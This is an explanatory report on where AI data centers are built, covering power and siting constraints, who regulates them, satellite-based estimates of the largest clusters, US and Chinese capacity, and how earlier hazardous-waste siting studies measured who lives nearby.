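# Where AI Data Centers Are Built: Who Bears the Costs and Who Gains Control

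## What is being built and what the choice of site decides

An AI data center is a building, or group of neighboring buildings, filled with computer chips specialized for artificial intelligence and the machinery that powers and cools them. Companies use these sites to create AI models and run them for customers. The largest models need so much computing that only a small number of very large sites can handle them. People who live near a site breathe the emissions from its generators and may share their water with its cooling system. Households on the same electricity grid may pay for part of the new wiring. The site can become a target in a war, and in peacetime the host country's government can give its operator orders. A site's burdens are the harms and expenses that fall on people who live near it or share its grid, water or security risk, whether or not they use its service.

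Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of the largest sites from satellite images and permits, counts several buildings as one data center when they stand close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km), share a hardware owner or a facility operator, and run AI hardware. This hardware includes graphics processors, or GPUs, which do many simple calculations at once, and custom chips such as Google's TPUs. Data centers are much older than the AI boom, and ordinary ones store photos, stream films and process online purchases, as Wiseman (2026), of Penn State's Center for Energy Law and Policy, notes. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a briefing for the US Congress, defines a "hyperscale" data center as one with at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, though some cover a million square feet. Frontier clusters are rarer. They are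 the largest groups of linked AI chips, able to train or run the most advanced models.

### Power as the measure of size

Floor space is a poor guide to how big a data center is, because manufacturers keep packing more computing into each square foot. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a refrigerator-sized rack of servers could by 2027 draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. The industry therefore measures a site by the rate at which it uses electricity, usually in megawatts (MW). By Wiseman's rough figures, one megawatt from a plant that runs around the clock supplies 400 to 600 American homes. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, about the output of one large nuclear reactor, and the biggest AI sites now exceed that.

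A data center's megawatt figure can mean several things. IT power is what the computing equipment alone draws. Total facility power adds cooling, lighting and losses in the wiring, and Epoch AI puts it 20 to 50% above IT power. Average draw is typically only 60 to 80% of capacity, because chips sit idle at times and need maintenance. Announcements often quote the power a company hopes to reach once the last building opens. Lawson and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that only about 50 to 60% of the capacity due in the next year or two will arrive on time.

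The sources also give different figures for overhead. Lawson and colleagues report that computers use roughly half of a data center's electricity, which would make total power about double IT power. But their figure describes data centers in general, and newer AI sites increasingly cool their chips with liquid, which takes less energy than chilling whole rooms of air. Epoch AI's range is probably the better guide for the largest AI sites.

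### Training and serving users

AI data centers do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates a model. Chips process enormous amounts of data, often for weeks or months, and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its output. Inference runs the finished model each time a user sends a request. No user is waiting for a training run to respond, so delay on outside networks is irrelevant and a company can train in a remote place far from the model's eventual users, according to Uptime Institute's *Choosing an AI training venue* (2026). Chips working on the same training run must constantly exchange results, which favors putting them side by side, but this constraint is loosening. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites in different states that supports a single job.

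Data centers that serve users benefit from being near them, though less than one might expect. Luo and Yang (2026), in *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand*, modeled how far requests could travel in search of cheaper or cleaner electricity. They gave each kind of request a delay budget, the longest wait it could tolerate: 100 to 300 milliseconds for interactive chat, 500 to 1,500 milliseconds for ordinary question answering, 5 to 60 seconds for software agents working in the background, and minutes to hours for bulk jobs. For routes without a measured delay, they assumed one millisecond per 200 km of fiber plus a fixed 20 milliseconds. Under that assumption, sending a request 4,000 km, about the width of the United States, adds 40 milliseconds. An interactive assistant that needs two such exchanges loses 80 milliseconds, possibly most of its budget. A background agent that needs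 ten loses 400 milliseconds from a budget of at least five seconds. Luo and Yang chose these budgets as illustrations, and they add that privacy law, or a long conversation already stored in one place, can prevent a request from being moved even when the delay would be acceptable.

Measurements suggest that queues for chips can delay answers more than distance does. In *WANSpec*, Martin and Dogar (2026) sent more than 900,000 requests from seven regions of Amazon's cloud to a small language model running in six, and timed how long the first piece of each answer took to arrive. At the median, the nearest region was fastest. At the 95th percentile, the time that only 5% of requests exceeded, requests from three busy regions (London, northern Virginia and Oregon) were answered sooner when sent to another continent. Martin and Dogar inferred the queue for chips because they could not see inside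 Amazon's system, but connection times stayed steady, which makes a network fault unlikely. They tested only one small model with very short prompts.

A developer of a large AI site therefore has wide latitude in where to build. Training can go almost anywhere with enough electricity, and much of serving can be done at the same sites, since the same chips do both. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that being near users still improves speed and lowers bandwidth costs. Proximity will matter more if serving takes a growing share of all computing, though analysts disagree about how fast that is happening.

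### What developers look for

Before the current boom, George Mason University's *Data Center Academic Report* (2022) ranked power and fiber-optic lines as the most important criteria for choosing a local site, and listed cooling water among the others. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia*, a report by the state legislature's auditors, attributes Northern Virginia's growth into the world's largest data center market to its strong fiber network, cheap and reliable energy, available land, closeness to big customers and a state tax incentive. Sites have to be large, flat and within reach of high-voltage lines, and AI campuses need a lot of land. The largest projects under way in Missouri cover 400 to 900 acres, according to Wiseman, and Meta's campus in Louisiana covers about 3,650.

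Quick permits have since become a higher priority in choosing a site. In *Data center site selection strategy update*, a law firm's note to its clients, Prisco (2026) observes that legislation and community action now shape site decisions as much as access to dedicated power does.

Janosov (2026), in *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data Centers?*, estimates how much room such requirements leave. The method divides the contiguous United States into 4,348 hexagons and searches for those that resemble the 40 already holding hyperscale sites in grid access, climate, terrain and land use. The main estimate is a national total of 24 to 78 GW, assuming companies keep building in the kinds of places they have favored so far. It cannot account for companies that bring their own power plants to places with weak grids, as some now plan to do.

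They do so because data centers can be built faster than the grid infrastructure needed to power them. Utilities design their systems for the few hours of the year when demand peaks, typically on the hottest summer afternoons and coldest winter nights. When a large customer applies to connect, the utility studies whether the extra load could overwhelm the system in those hours. If it could, the customer must wait for new lines or power plants, which Lawson and colleagues report typically take several years longer to build than the data center. JD Supra's *The DATA Act of 2026 and the Future of Data Center Development* cites a figure of five to ten years from a congressional hearing. IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data center capacity that companies plan to build worldwide by 2030.

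A developer facing that wait can look for a region with spare capacity, or for a recently retired power plant that could restart. It can also offer to cut its demand in peak hours, which may persuade the utility to connect it sooner. Companies with climate goals often sign contracts with distant power plants, but this doesn't shorten the wait because the electricity still arrives over the grid. The remaining option is on-site generation, in which power plants at the data center supply it directly. Developers mostly choose natural gas because they can install gas plants in one to three years if they can get permits and equipment.

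Generating power on site can protect a project against delay, but it is expensive. Without the grid as backup, the site needs spare machines, and the IEA calculates that reliable supply from on-site gas requires 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the load. Turbines are also scarce, so the IEA doubts that on-site generation is faster at scale. Most developers still prefer the grid. Lawson and colleagues cite an industry database in which a quarter of planned US capacity was to rely on on-site power, but only about 2 GW of that was running by mid-2026.

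The choice between on-site turbines and a grid connection makes a large difference to the neighbors. On-site turbines release exhaust next to the site's fence. If the data center connects to the grid instead, the fuel is burned at power plants elsewhere, and the cost of new lines may spread to ratepayers, meaning everyone who pays the utility for electricity.

### Who decides

No single body approves a data center. According to Wiseman and to Lawson and colleagues, the powers in the United States are divided roughly as follows.

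| Party | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Developer | Where to apply, how to get power, when to give up and go elsewhere |
| Utility, with the regional grid operator where there is one | Whether and when the site can connect, and what has to be built first |
| State utility regulator | What the data center and other customers pay for electricity |
| County or city | Zoning, and with it noise, lighting and appearance |
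| State | Most air and water permits, routes for power lines, how much power local governments keep |
| National government | Interstate transmission, baseline air and water rules, use of federal land |
| Host state (the country where the site stands) | Which law binds the building, the machines and the staff |

The word "developer" often refers to several companies. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) lists a site that QTS built, where Microsoft is the tenant and owns the chips, and OpenAI is a likely user. The operator, the company that runs a data center or sells computing from it, doesn't have to own the building, so a resident with a complaint may have trouble finding out which company to contact.

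Levels of government also conflict with each other. West Virginia has removed local control over the data centers it certifies as "high impact". In some states, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*, energy commissions decide where large users may connect to the grid, and in effect where they may build. In July 2026 New York became the first state to declare a statewide moratorium, a temporary halt on permits for new data centers, and in August the governor of Texas ordered a pause until officials had audited the projects waiting to connect to the grid.

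### Who bears the harm, who had a say, whose interests counted

Environmental justice is both the study of and the demand for fairness in who bears environmental harm and who has a say in it. Scholars commonly divide it into distribution, procedure and recognition.

Distribution concerns who bears the harm and who gets the benefit. For a data center, a researcher compares the people near it with people elsewhere, by income, race or health, and weighs the exhaust and the bills against the tax revenue and the jobs. Procedure concerns whether residents had a say, which includes hearing about the plan in time, seeing the figures behind it, and being able to refuse it. Researchers can look for evidence of this in hearing records, permit files and votes. Recognition concerns whose interests were considered at all, and is harder to observe. For example, people conducting a noise study may place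 microphones at the nearest houses but none at a trailer park whose residents rent their plots, because nobody thought of those tenants as affected.

A fair answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a fair answer to the others. A town can vote freely for a data center after a well-run hearing while most of the exhaust drifts over the next town, which had no vote. A siting process can also spread pollution evenly across rich and poor districts without consulting either.

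### Who can give the operator orders

Security analysts also consider how the choice of site affects which government can inspect a frontier cluster, restrict what it does or shut it down. That depends heavily on jurisdiction, a government's legal power to make and enforce rules over a person, place or activity. A cluster holds expensive chips and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Brookings warns that a host state's law may compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates. It also warns that a country that hosts much of another's computing gains leverage in a dispute, because moving the machines would be expensive. Governments that want to avoid such dependence speak of compute sovereignty, a country's ability to control the AI computing it depends on.

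Domestic law can also give others control over a data center. A 2025 Texas law allows grid operators to disconnect data centers in a power emergency. The law is meant to keep power on for other customers, but disconnecting a cluster has the same effect as any other order to stop.

### One imagined site

Suppose a company wants a site with a total power demand of 1 GW, mainly for training. If the site used 60 to 80% of that on average, it would consume 5 to 7 terawatt-hours a year, around 3% of what all US data centers used in 2024, according to the federal estimate that Lawson and colleagues cite. The company finds 600 acres beside a gas pipeline in a rural American county. The utility says a full connection will take six years, so the company orders turbines totaling 1.3 to 1.7 GW.

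When the company signed for that land, it determined which homes lie downwind of the turbines, which wells and rivers the cooling system may draw on, and which utility's customers will share the grid if the connection is eventually built. The county board will vote on the zoning, but it does not represent families across the county line. Its records may leave out tenants and seasonal farm workers if its consultants speak only to landowners. State officials will decide on the air permit, and American courts and agencies will have authority over the machines.

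Suppose a foreign government offers the same company full power in two years, and the company accepts. The American county keeps its clean air but loses the tax revenue. People in the other country live beside the turbines, under whatever rules on notice and objection it has. Its government can now send inspectors or cut the power, and if war breaks out there, the cluster is within range of attack. Customers of the finished model would probably see no difference, since training does not depend on where they are. The company may have compared the two offers mainly on when full power would arrive.

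## Counts and satellite surveys of where the largest clusters stand

Companies seldom publish the size of their AI data centers, so outsiders have to estimate it. The most detailed public attempt is Epoch AI's database, which began in November 2025 with 13 American sites. By late 2026 it covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), large sites are hard to hide because their chips would overheat without massive cooling equipment, most of which sits outdoors where satellites can photograph it.

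### From a satellite image to megawatts

The search starts with news reports, company announcements, industry databases and social media. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of Madison County, Mississippi, where the press had reported Amazon data centers without an exact address. Researchers scanned images of the county, noticed a large patch of newly cleared land, and recognized the buildings beside it because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. To tell a data center from a warehouse, they look for cooling units, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation in the same place.

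They then look for permits. American developers normally need an air permit for diesel backup generators, and the permit file lists the number of generators and the power of each. Developers have often bought enough generators to cover a site's peak demand, so their total power is a rough guide to the site's size. It is a worse guide at the largest AI sites, which increasingly install less backup.

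If no better figure exists, the estimate comes from the cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so the amount of heat a site can remove indicates how much power its computers can draw. Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical relationship between a unit's cooling capacity and features visible from above, such as the number and width of its fans. The calculation is then:

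IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead term allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the same equipment has to remove. Total facility power is IT power multiplied by a ratio called peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), which defaults to 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

An image of one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, from which the model estimates 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 MW by standard industry conversions. Because the overhead factor is between 1 and 1.2, the computers could draw between 175 and 210 MW.

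Where another estimate existed, Epoch AI's model gave results between 77% and 118% of it, but Epoch AI had adjusted the model using those same cases, so the comparison probably makes the model look more accurate than it is. A further analysis found that estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. The researchers first estimated an impossible 1.5 GW for a single building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Outsiders would have trouble repeating the image analysis. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the published method concentrates on energy calculations and does not explain in detail how to analyze the images.

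Researchers can compare several kinds of evidence for well-documented sites. Epoch AI has six sources for the total power of each building at Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that OpenAI uses. The figures range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

### From megawatts to computing capacity

Two sites with the same power can differ greatly in computing capacity because some chips do more per watt. If the chip type is unknown, Epoch AI infers it from the owner's purchases, assuming that chips go into service about three months after their sale. It divides IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, to get the number of chips. It then multiplies that number by the chip's peak speed and converts the result to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed. One H100 performs about two quadrillion low-precision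 operations a second.

In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimated that the site of that name, which belongs to SpaceX's AI business, had 946 MW of IT power and computing capacity equal to 1.11 million H100s. Each of its Nvidia chips does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so the site would hold roughly 445,000 chips, each using about 2.1 kW of IT power. Computing estimates are less reliable than power estimates because they carry over any error in the power figure and add the risk of guessing the wrong chip. They also measure peak arithmetic speed, while a real training run depends on memory and networking as well.

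### The largest sites

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated November 6, ranks the New Carlisle site in Indiana first, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Amazon owns the chips there and Anthropic uses them. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is second with about 946 MW, and Abilene is third with about 824 MW. Within weeks, an update to the database raised Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which moved it ahead of New Carlisle.

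| Site | State | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

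In the update's figures, New Carlisle drops to third place by computing capacity because Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips, which do less computing per megawatt. The ranking by power is also uncertain, because with an error factor of 1.4 New Carlisle could have anywhere from 740 to 1,450 MW, a range that includes the central estimates for both Colossus 2 and Abilene.

New Carlisle's power can also be converted into annual electricity use. Its 1,037 MW of IT power times 1.2 gives about 1,244 MW for the whole facility. At full power for all 8,760 hours of a year, it would use 10.9 terawatt-hours. At a load factor of 70%, the middle of the 60 to 80% range that Epoch AI considers typical, it would use about 7.6. Using 60% or 80% instead changes the result by about one terawatt-hour, while the uncertainty in the power estimate alone gives a range of 5.4 to 10.7 terawatt-hours.

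The largest site by computing capacity changed six times between August 2024 and March 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled about every ten months. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has the largest planned capacity, with 2,263 MW due in 2028, followed by New Carlisle (1,925 MW), a Stargate site in New Mexico (1,750 MW) and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana (1,632 MW).

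Announced sites that never get built are a smaller problem here than in industry lists, because Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has begun and completion looks likely. Its forecasts are still affected by delays. Construction of Fairwater Wisconsin's second phase paused in January 2025, and Epoch AI's forecast for finishing the site has slipped from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI also first forecast that Prometheus would pass 1 GW of total power in May 2026. Late that year, Prometheus had 676 MW of IT power, which puts its total power below 1 GW under either default ratio.

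Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that the July list had just over 60 sites and covered about 27%. Much of the growth since then must come from finding sites that already existed, so a longer list is poor evidence of a building boom. The database is more likely to miss sites under 100 MW and Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. It therefore probably understates Amazon's share.

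### The United States, China and elsewhere

The United States leads every available count. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025) puts its share of the world's hyperscale capacity at 55%, up from 52% three years earlier. According to Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026), 20 states or metropolitan areas hold 60% of the total, and 15 of them are American. Northern Virginia has 11% and Beijing 6%, according to Oladimeji's *20 Markets Hold 60% Of Hyperscale Data Center Capacity* (2026). Dublin is the only European market in the top 20.

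These shares cover all the computing of 21 large internet companies, not only AI. The American lead is wider for AI chips alone. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 70% for the United States and 15% for China.

China's shortfall also shows at individual sites. Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the country's largest AI data centers and belongs to Huawei, its biggest developer of AI chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but the estimate leaves out the northern zone because it has too few cooling towers for AI servers. Four finished buildings elsewhere on the campus had enough cooling for 286 MW. By August three of these appeared to be running,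 because some satellite images showed water vapor over the towers and others showed colored ghosts at the cooling fans, which appear when the blades are turning.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that 170 MW is in operation, after using a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the area to adjust the site's capacity for empty racks. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei installs chips four months after their sale, and estimated that the site held 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 had the equivalent of 1.11 million H100s at that point. Horinger's total was about 7% of that, or 5.5% of Colossus 2's updated figure.

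Horinger had 18% of Colossus 2's megawatts, so the gap in power was much narrower than the gap in computing capacity. The rest of the computing gap comes from the chips. A 910C has about three quarters of the capacity of an H100 and less than a third of the capacity of each Nvidia chip in Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag to US export controls. Even the top of their interval would leave Horinger at 13% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

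Satellite images show that data centers have replaced villages at Horinger. A national strategy called "East Data, West Compute" has directed computing away from China's crowded regions since 2022, according to *The Production of Cloud* (2026), from an Architecture of Territory design studio at ETH Zurich.

It is harder to say whether China has a bigger site that outsiders have not found. Cottier and Bye searched the major hubs and found only two others likely to match Horinger, at Ulanqab and Wuhu. The Zurich studio, mapping a cluster northwest of Beijing, ran into blurred satellite images, misaligned street maps and official databases that users abroad could not always open. Epoch AI buys its own high-resolution images, which should get around the blurring, but it has no similar way to make up for missing permits, which are its best evidence of what a company intends to build. TechNode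 (2026) relays a press report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia that would eventually reach gigawatt-scale power. Any such plan would depend on how many chips Huawei can make.

Elsewhere the sites are smaller and fewer. Epoch AI lists two in and around Johor Bahru, Malaysia. Synergy Research Group counts Johor and Jakarta among the fastest-growing markets, while Dublin, Amsterdam and Singapore have slipped because of local constraints. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to balance its map, so a count by country understates the American lead. These maps do not establish who controls a site, which depends on its operator as well as its location.

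### From northern Virginia toward Texas and the countryside

American data centers have long clustered around northern Virginia, Dallas and Phoenix, with some drift toward the edges of smaller cities (Ma, 2026, *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*). Newer building is spreading out. Synergy Research Group reports that hyperscale capacity in Texas grew 71% in a year, compared with 36% worldwide, and that northern Virginia is less prominent in new plans than it was. Of the sites Epoch AI tracks, 15 are in Texas and seven each are in Ohio and Virginia. Data Center Frontier's *The Rural Data Center Boom Comes Into Focus* (2026) attributes the shift mainly to available power.

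The clearest evidence that data centers are moving to the countryside comes from the Pew Research Center. In *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, Seets and Radde (2026) matched addresses from a February 2026 industry database to the Census Bureau's map of urban and rural land. They found that 13% of the more than 3,000 operating data centers were in rural areas, compared with 67% of the more than 1,500 planned ones. The bureau counts all land outside towns and cities as rural, so some of these sites are probably just beyond the suburbs. The finding that 39% of planned sites are in counties with no data center is therefore better evidence that the industry is reaching new places.

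Virginia still has more planned data centers than any other state, 287 compared with 170 in Texas. This may be partly because building is moving within the state, since southern Virginia is among Synergy's high-growth markets. It is also partly because Pew's count, by Seets and Radde, includes "land banked" projects, where a developer holds a site for later. The count leaves out canceled and uncertain projects, but some of the land banked ones will never be built.

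A count of facilities also gives a 5 MW server hall the same weight as a 1,000 MW campus. Pew's table lists 38 operating data centers in Indiana and 148 in New York, but Indiana has the large New Carlisle campus. The five sites in the table above account for 28% of the IT power in Epoch AI's whole list. A map of facilities can show how many communities have a data center nearby, but it can be misleading about where grid strain and exhaust are greatest.

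A map of data centers by power capacity may not show where their exhaust is emitted. Colossus 2 appears on such a map in Tennessee, but its operator put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get them approved faster.

As data centers move to the countryside, fewer people live close to each new site. Pew found that 38% of Americans live within five miles of an operating data center, and that the planned ones would add only another 4%, which is still about 13 million people. Researchers have to match sites to census data to learn whether these people are poorer or less likely to be white than the rest of the country.

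Ma examined whether new power plants follow data centers by comparing data center floor area with new generating capacity in about 3,000 counties from 2010 to 2024, using machine learning to control for income, population density and other county differences. A 2.7-fold increase in floor area was associated with about 3 MW of extra new capacity in the same county and year, which is small compared with what even a modest data center draws. Capacity appeared to jump three years after a county's first data center, which would fit the time a power plant takes to build, but the confidence interval for that jump includes zero. The effect was strong in the West and absent in the South and Midwest, where, according to Pew, three quarters of planned sites are located. Ma's data do not distinguish AI data centers from others. They also omit power from plants in other counties, so the study is weak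 evidence on whether supply is keeping up.

### How much room is left

Janosov's feasibility study gives a main estimate of 24 to 78 GW for the contiguous United States, and a second calculation gave 26 to 106 GW. Both score each area separately on its power supply and its environment and keep the lower score, so a cool climate cannot make up for a weak grid. They use the same data, and Janosov presents their agreement as a test of robustness, not independent confirmation.

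The industry's plans would use up much of that room. Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) counts about 45 GW of IT capacity in the firm American pipeline, beyond existing capacity. But Janosov's ceiling is probably too low, because the study multiplies the suitable area by the power density of existing hyperscale sites and puts those sites' current demand at only 4.5 to 5 GW. The AI sites in Epoch AI's data alone, most of them American, total about three times that much.

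Janosov gives no total in acres, and one can't be calculated from the paper's stated cell size of about 25 square kilometers. The 4,348 cells are supposed to cover the whole contiguous United States, but at that size they would cover an area about as big as Virginia. Meta's Hyperion, which plans 1,632 MW of IT power on about 3,650 acres, provides a basis for a rough estimate. At that density, 78 GW would need around 270 square miles, four times the area of Washington, D.C. Developers could find many times that much flat ground, but far less of it has a strong enough grid nearby.

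## How earlier research measured who lives near hazardous sites

Researchers who match sites to census data have to decide what distance counts as near and whom to compare the neighbors with. Depending on those two decisions, they can find a wide racial gap or none around the same sites. Researchers discovered this while studying hazardous waste, industrial by-products that are especially dangerous to health and the environment.

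### Warren County and the first counts

In 1978 somebody illegally dumped PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals, along 241 miles of road in North Carolina. The state decided to bury the contaminated soil and looked at more than 90 locations. Two passed its tests, one in Chatham County and one in Warren County, and officials considered them essentially equivalent. Chatham County refused to sell its land and the state had no power to take it, so the soil went to a Warren County township with 804 residents. Of those residents, 66% were Black, compared with 22% of the state's population. This account comes from *Siting of Hazardous Waste Landfills* (1983) by GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress.

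In 1982 residents and civil rights groups tried to stop the landfill through civil disobedience, and police made more than 500 arrests. The local chapter of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, asked a federal court to intervene on grounds of racial discrimination. The court refused, reasoning that nobody in the earlier hearings and lawsuits had suggested race as a motive.

Members of Congress then asked GAO whether such landfills tended to be in Black or poor communities. In eight southeastern states, GAO found four landfills that were not part of an industrial plant. In the 1980 census, the areas around them were 90%, 66%, 52% and 38% Black, and at least 26% of residents in each area were below the poverty line. The host states were 22% to 30% Black, according to legal scholar Vicki Been's *Locally Undesirable Land Uses in Minority Neighborhoods* (1994). Four landfills are too few to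 establish a pattern, and GAO did not examine why these sites were chosen or who lived nearby when the landfills opened.

The United Church of Christ's Commission for Racial Justice, one of the groups that had joined the protest, followed it with a national study. *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* (1987) compared zip code areas with and without the country's 415 commercial hazardous waste facilities, which accept other companies' waste for a fee. On average, minorities made up 12% of the population in areas with no facility, 24% in areas with one, and 38% in areas with two or more or with one of the country's five largest landfills. Race was a stronger predictor of where the facilities were than income or home values, even after the Commission controlled for region and urbanization.

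The Commission also reported that three in five Black and Hispanic Americans lived in communities with abandoned or uncontrolled toxic waste sites. That figure is much weaker evidence of inequality because more than half of all Americans lived in such communities. Been puts the shares at 57% for Black and Hispanic residents and 54% for white residents.

### The tract method and the distance method

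Zip code areas can be large, so minority residents of a zip code with a facility may live miles from it. In *Hazardous Waste Facilities*, Anderton, Anderson and colleagues (1994) instead used census tracts, statistical areas of roughly 4,000 people. They compared tracts with and without a facility, only within metropolitan areas that had at least one. The Black share was slightly lower in the tracts with a facility.

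Been points out that tracts are useful because the Census Bureau keeps their boundaries fairly stable, gives them similar population sizes and tries to group similar people in each one. But exhaust and falling house prices do not stop at a tract boundary, and a facility may stand right beside one.

Suppose a plant stands at the edge of a tract of 1,000 people, of whom 100, or 10%, are Black. Another 9,000 people live just across the boundary, of whom 8,100, or 90%, are Black. The tract method counts only the people in the plant's own tract, so it gives a Black share of 10%. The distance method counts the people within a circle around the plant. If the circle includes everyone on both sides of the boundary, 8,200 of the 10,000 people counted, or 82%, are Black.

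The tract method also distorts the comparison group, because it counts the 9,000 people across the boundary as living away from the plant. If the rest of the county has 90,000 people, 20% of them Black, the comparison group becomes 99,000 people, 26% of them Black. An analyst using tracts would conclude that Black residents are underrepresented near the plant, where they make up 10% of the population, compared with 26% elsewhere. An analyst using the circle would find them heavily overrepresented, at 82% near the plant and 20% elsewhere.

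At one of GAO's four landfills, in Sumter County, South Carolina, the census area around the site had a smaller Black share of residents than the areas nearby. It was 38% Black, the lowest share among the four landfills, while the three neighboring areas GAO listed with borders within about four miles were 92%, 74% and 69% Black. The site's area and these three neighbors had about 2,600 residents in total, roughly 65% of them Black.

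Paul Mohai and Robin Saha found in *Reassessing racial and socioeconomic disparities in environmental justice research* (2006) that 49% of the country's commercial hazardous waste facilities stood within a quarter mile of the edge of their census tract, and 71% within half a mile. The tracts ranged from less than a tenth of a square mile to more than 7,500 square miles. Some people in a host tract therefore lived nowhere near the facility, while many of its closest neighbors lived in other tracts and were counted in the comparison group.

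Researchers using the distance method need a rule for tracts that the circle cuts through. Under 50% areal containment, they count a whole tract if at least half its area is inside the circle and leave it out otherwise. Under areal apportionment, they count each tract's population in proportion to the share of its area inside. If a smaller circle around the imagined plant covered a quarter of the plant's tract and 60% of the tract next door, containment would give 90% and apportionment 86%. Researchers who use apportionment assume that people are spread evenly across each tract, which can be badly wrong in a large rural one.

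In *Racial Inequality in the Distribution of Hazardous Waste*, Mohai and Saha (2007) applied both methods to the same 608 facilities, from a list Been had compiled, and the same 1990 census to isolate the effect of the method. With the tract method, people of color made up 25.4% of residents in tracts with a facility and 24.2% elsewhere. Counting all tracts mostly within a mile of a facility changed those figures to 46.2% and 24.0%. With apportionment, people of color made up 43.2% of residents inside the circles. The gap in poverty rates grew from half a percentage point to 7.6 points. "Our study shows that race matters a lot more than previous studies show," Mohai said of the 2006 paper in the University of Michigan's *Katrina aftermath shows importance of environmental justice studies*.

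The size of the gap still depends on the comparison group. Of the 608 facilities, 519 were in metropolitan areas, where people of color were more likely to live, so a comparison with the whole country partly measures the industry's preference for cities. Anderton and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing only within metropolitan areas. Mohai and Saha addressed it in a separate test that compared circles around the facilities with circles around 608 random points, split between metropolitan and other areas in the same proportion. The Black and Hispanic shares of the population still predicted where facilities were located after controls for income, poverty, education and occupation, but neither share did with the tract method. The boundary problem is therefore a more convincing explanation of the earlier null results than the choice of comparison group.

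Neither method settles whether to measure a group's share of the population or the number of its members exposed. Suppose a company can build in a community of 5,000 people, 12% of them people of color, or in one of 1,000 people, 20% of them people of color. If the national share is 12%, most researchers would call only the second choice disproportionate. Yet the second would expose 200 people of color, compared with 600 for the first. Researchers can use the share to judge whether a group bears more than its portion of the burden, but they need the head count to know how many of its members bear it.

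Results for one kind of site may not hold for another, so data centers need their own counts of who lives nearby. In *Hazardous and Nonhazardous Waste* (1995), GAO sampled ordinary municipal landfills and found that fewer than half had a higher share of minority or low-income residents within a mile than in the rest of the county.

### Which came first

A racial or income gap measured today may have arisen after a facility opened. Between 17% and 20% of American households moved each year in the 1970s and 1980s, according to Been. A waste site can lower nearby home prices and drive out people who can afford to leave, and the lower prices attract poorer buyers. Discrimination by sellers, landlords and banks can then steer Black families of any income toward the least desirable areas. In that case, a company could have chosen a site without regard to race and still have minority neighbors twenty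 years later.

Vicki Been tested whether sites were placed in Black communities or drew Black residents later. She returned to two well-known studies and looked up who lived near each site around the time it opened. The areas around the four landfills in the GAO study already had Black population shares 1.6 to 3.3 times those of their states. Afterward, the Black share fell at all four. At two of the South Carolina sites, it fell by about a third between 1970 and 1990, while the state's share barely changed. These landfills had been placed in Black communities, and there was no sign that they drew more Black residents.

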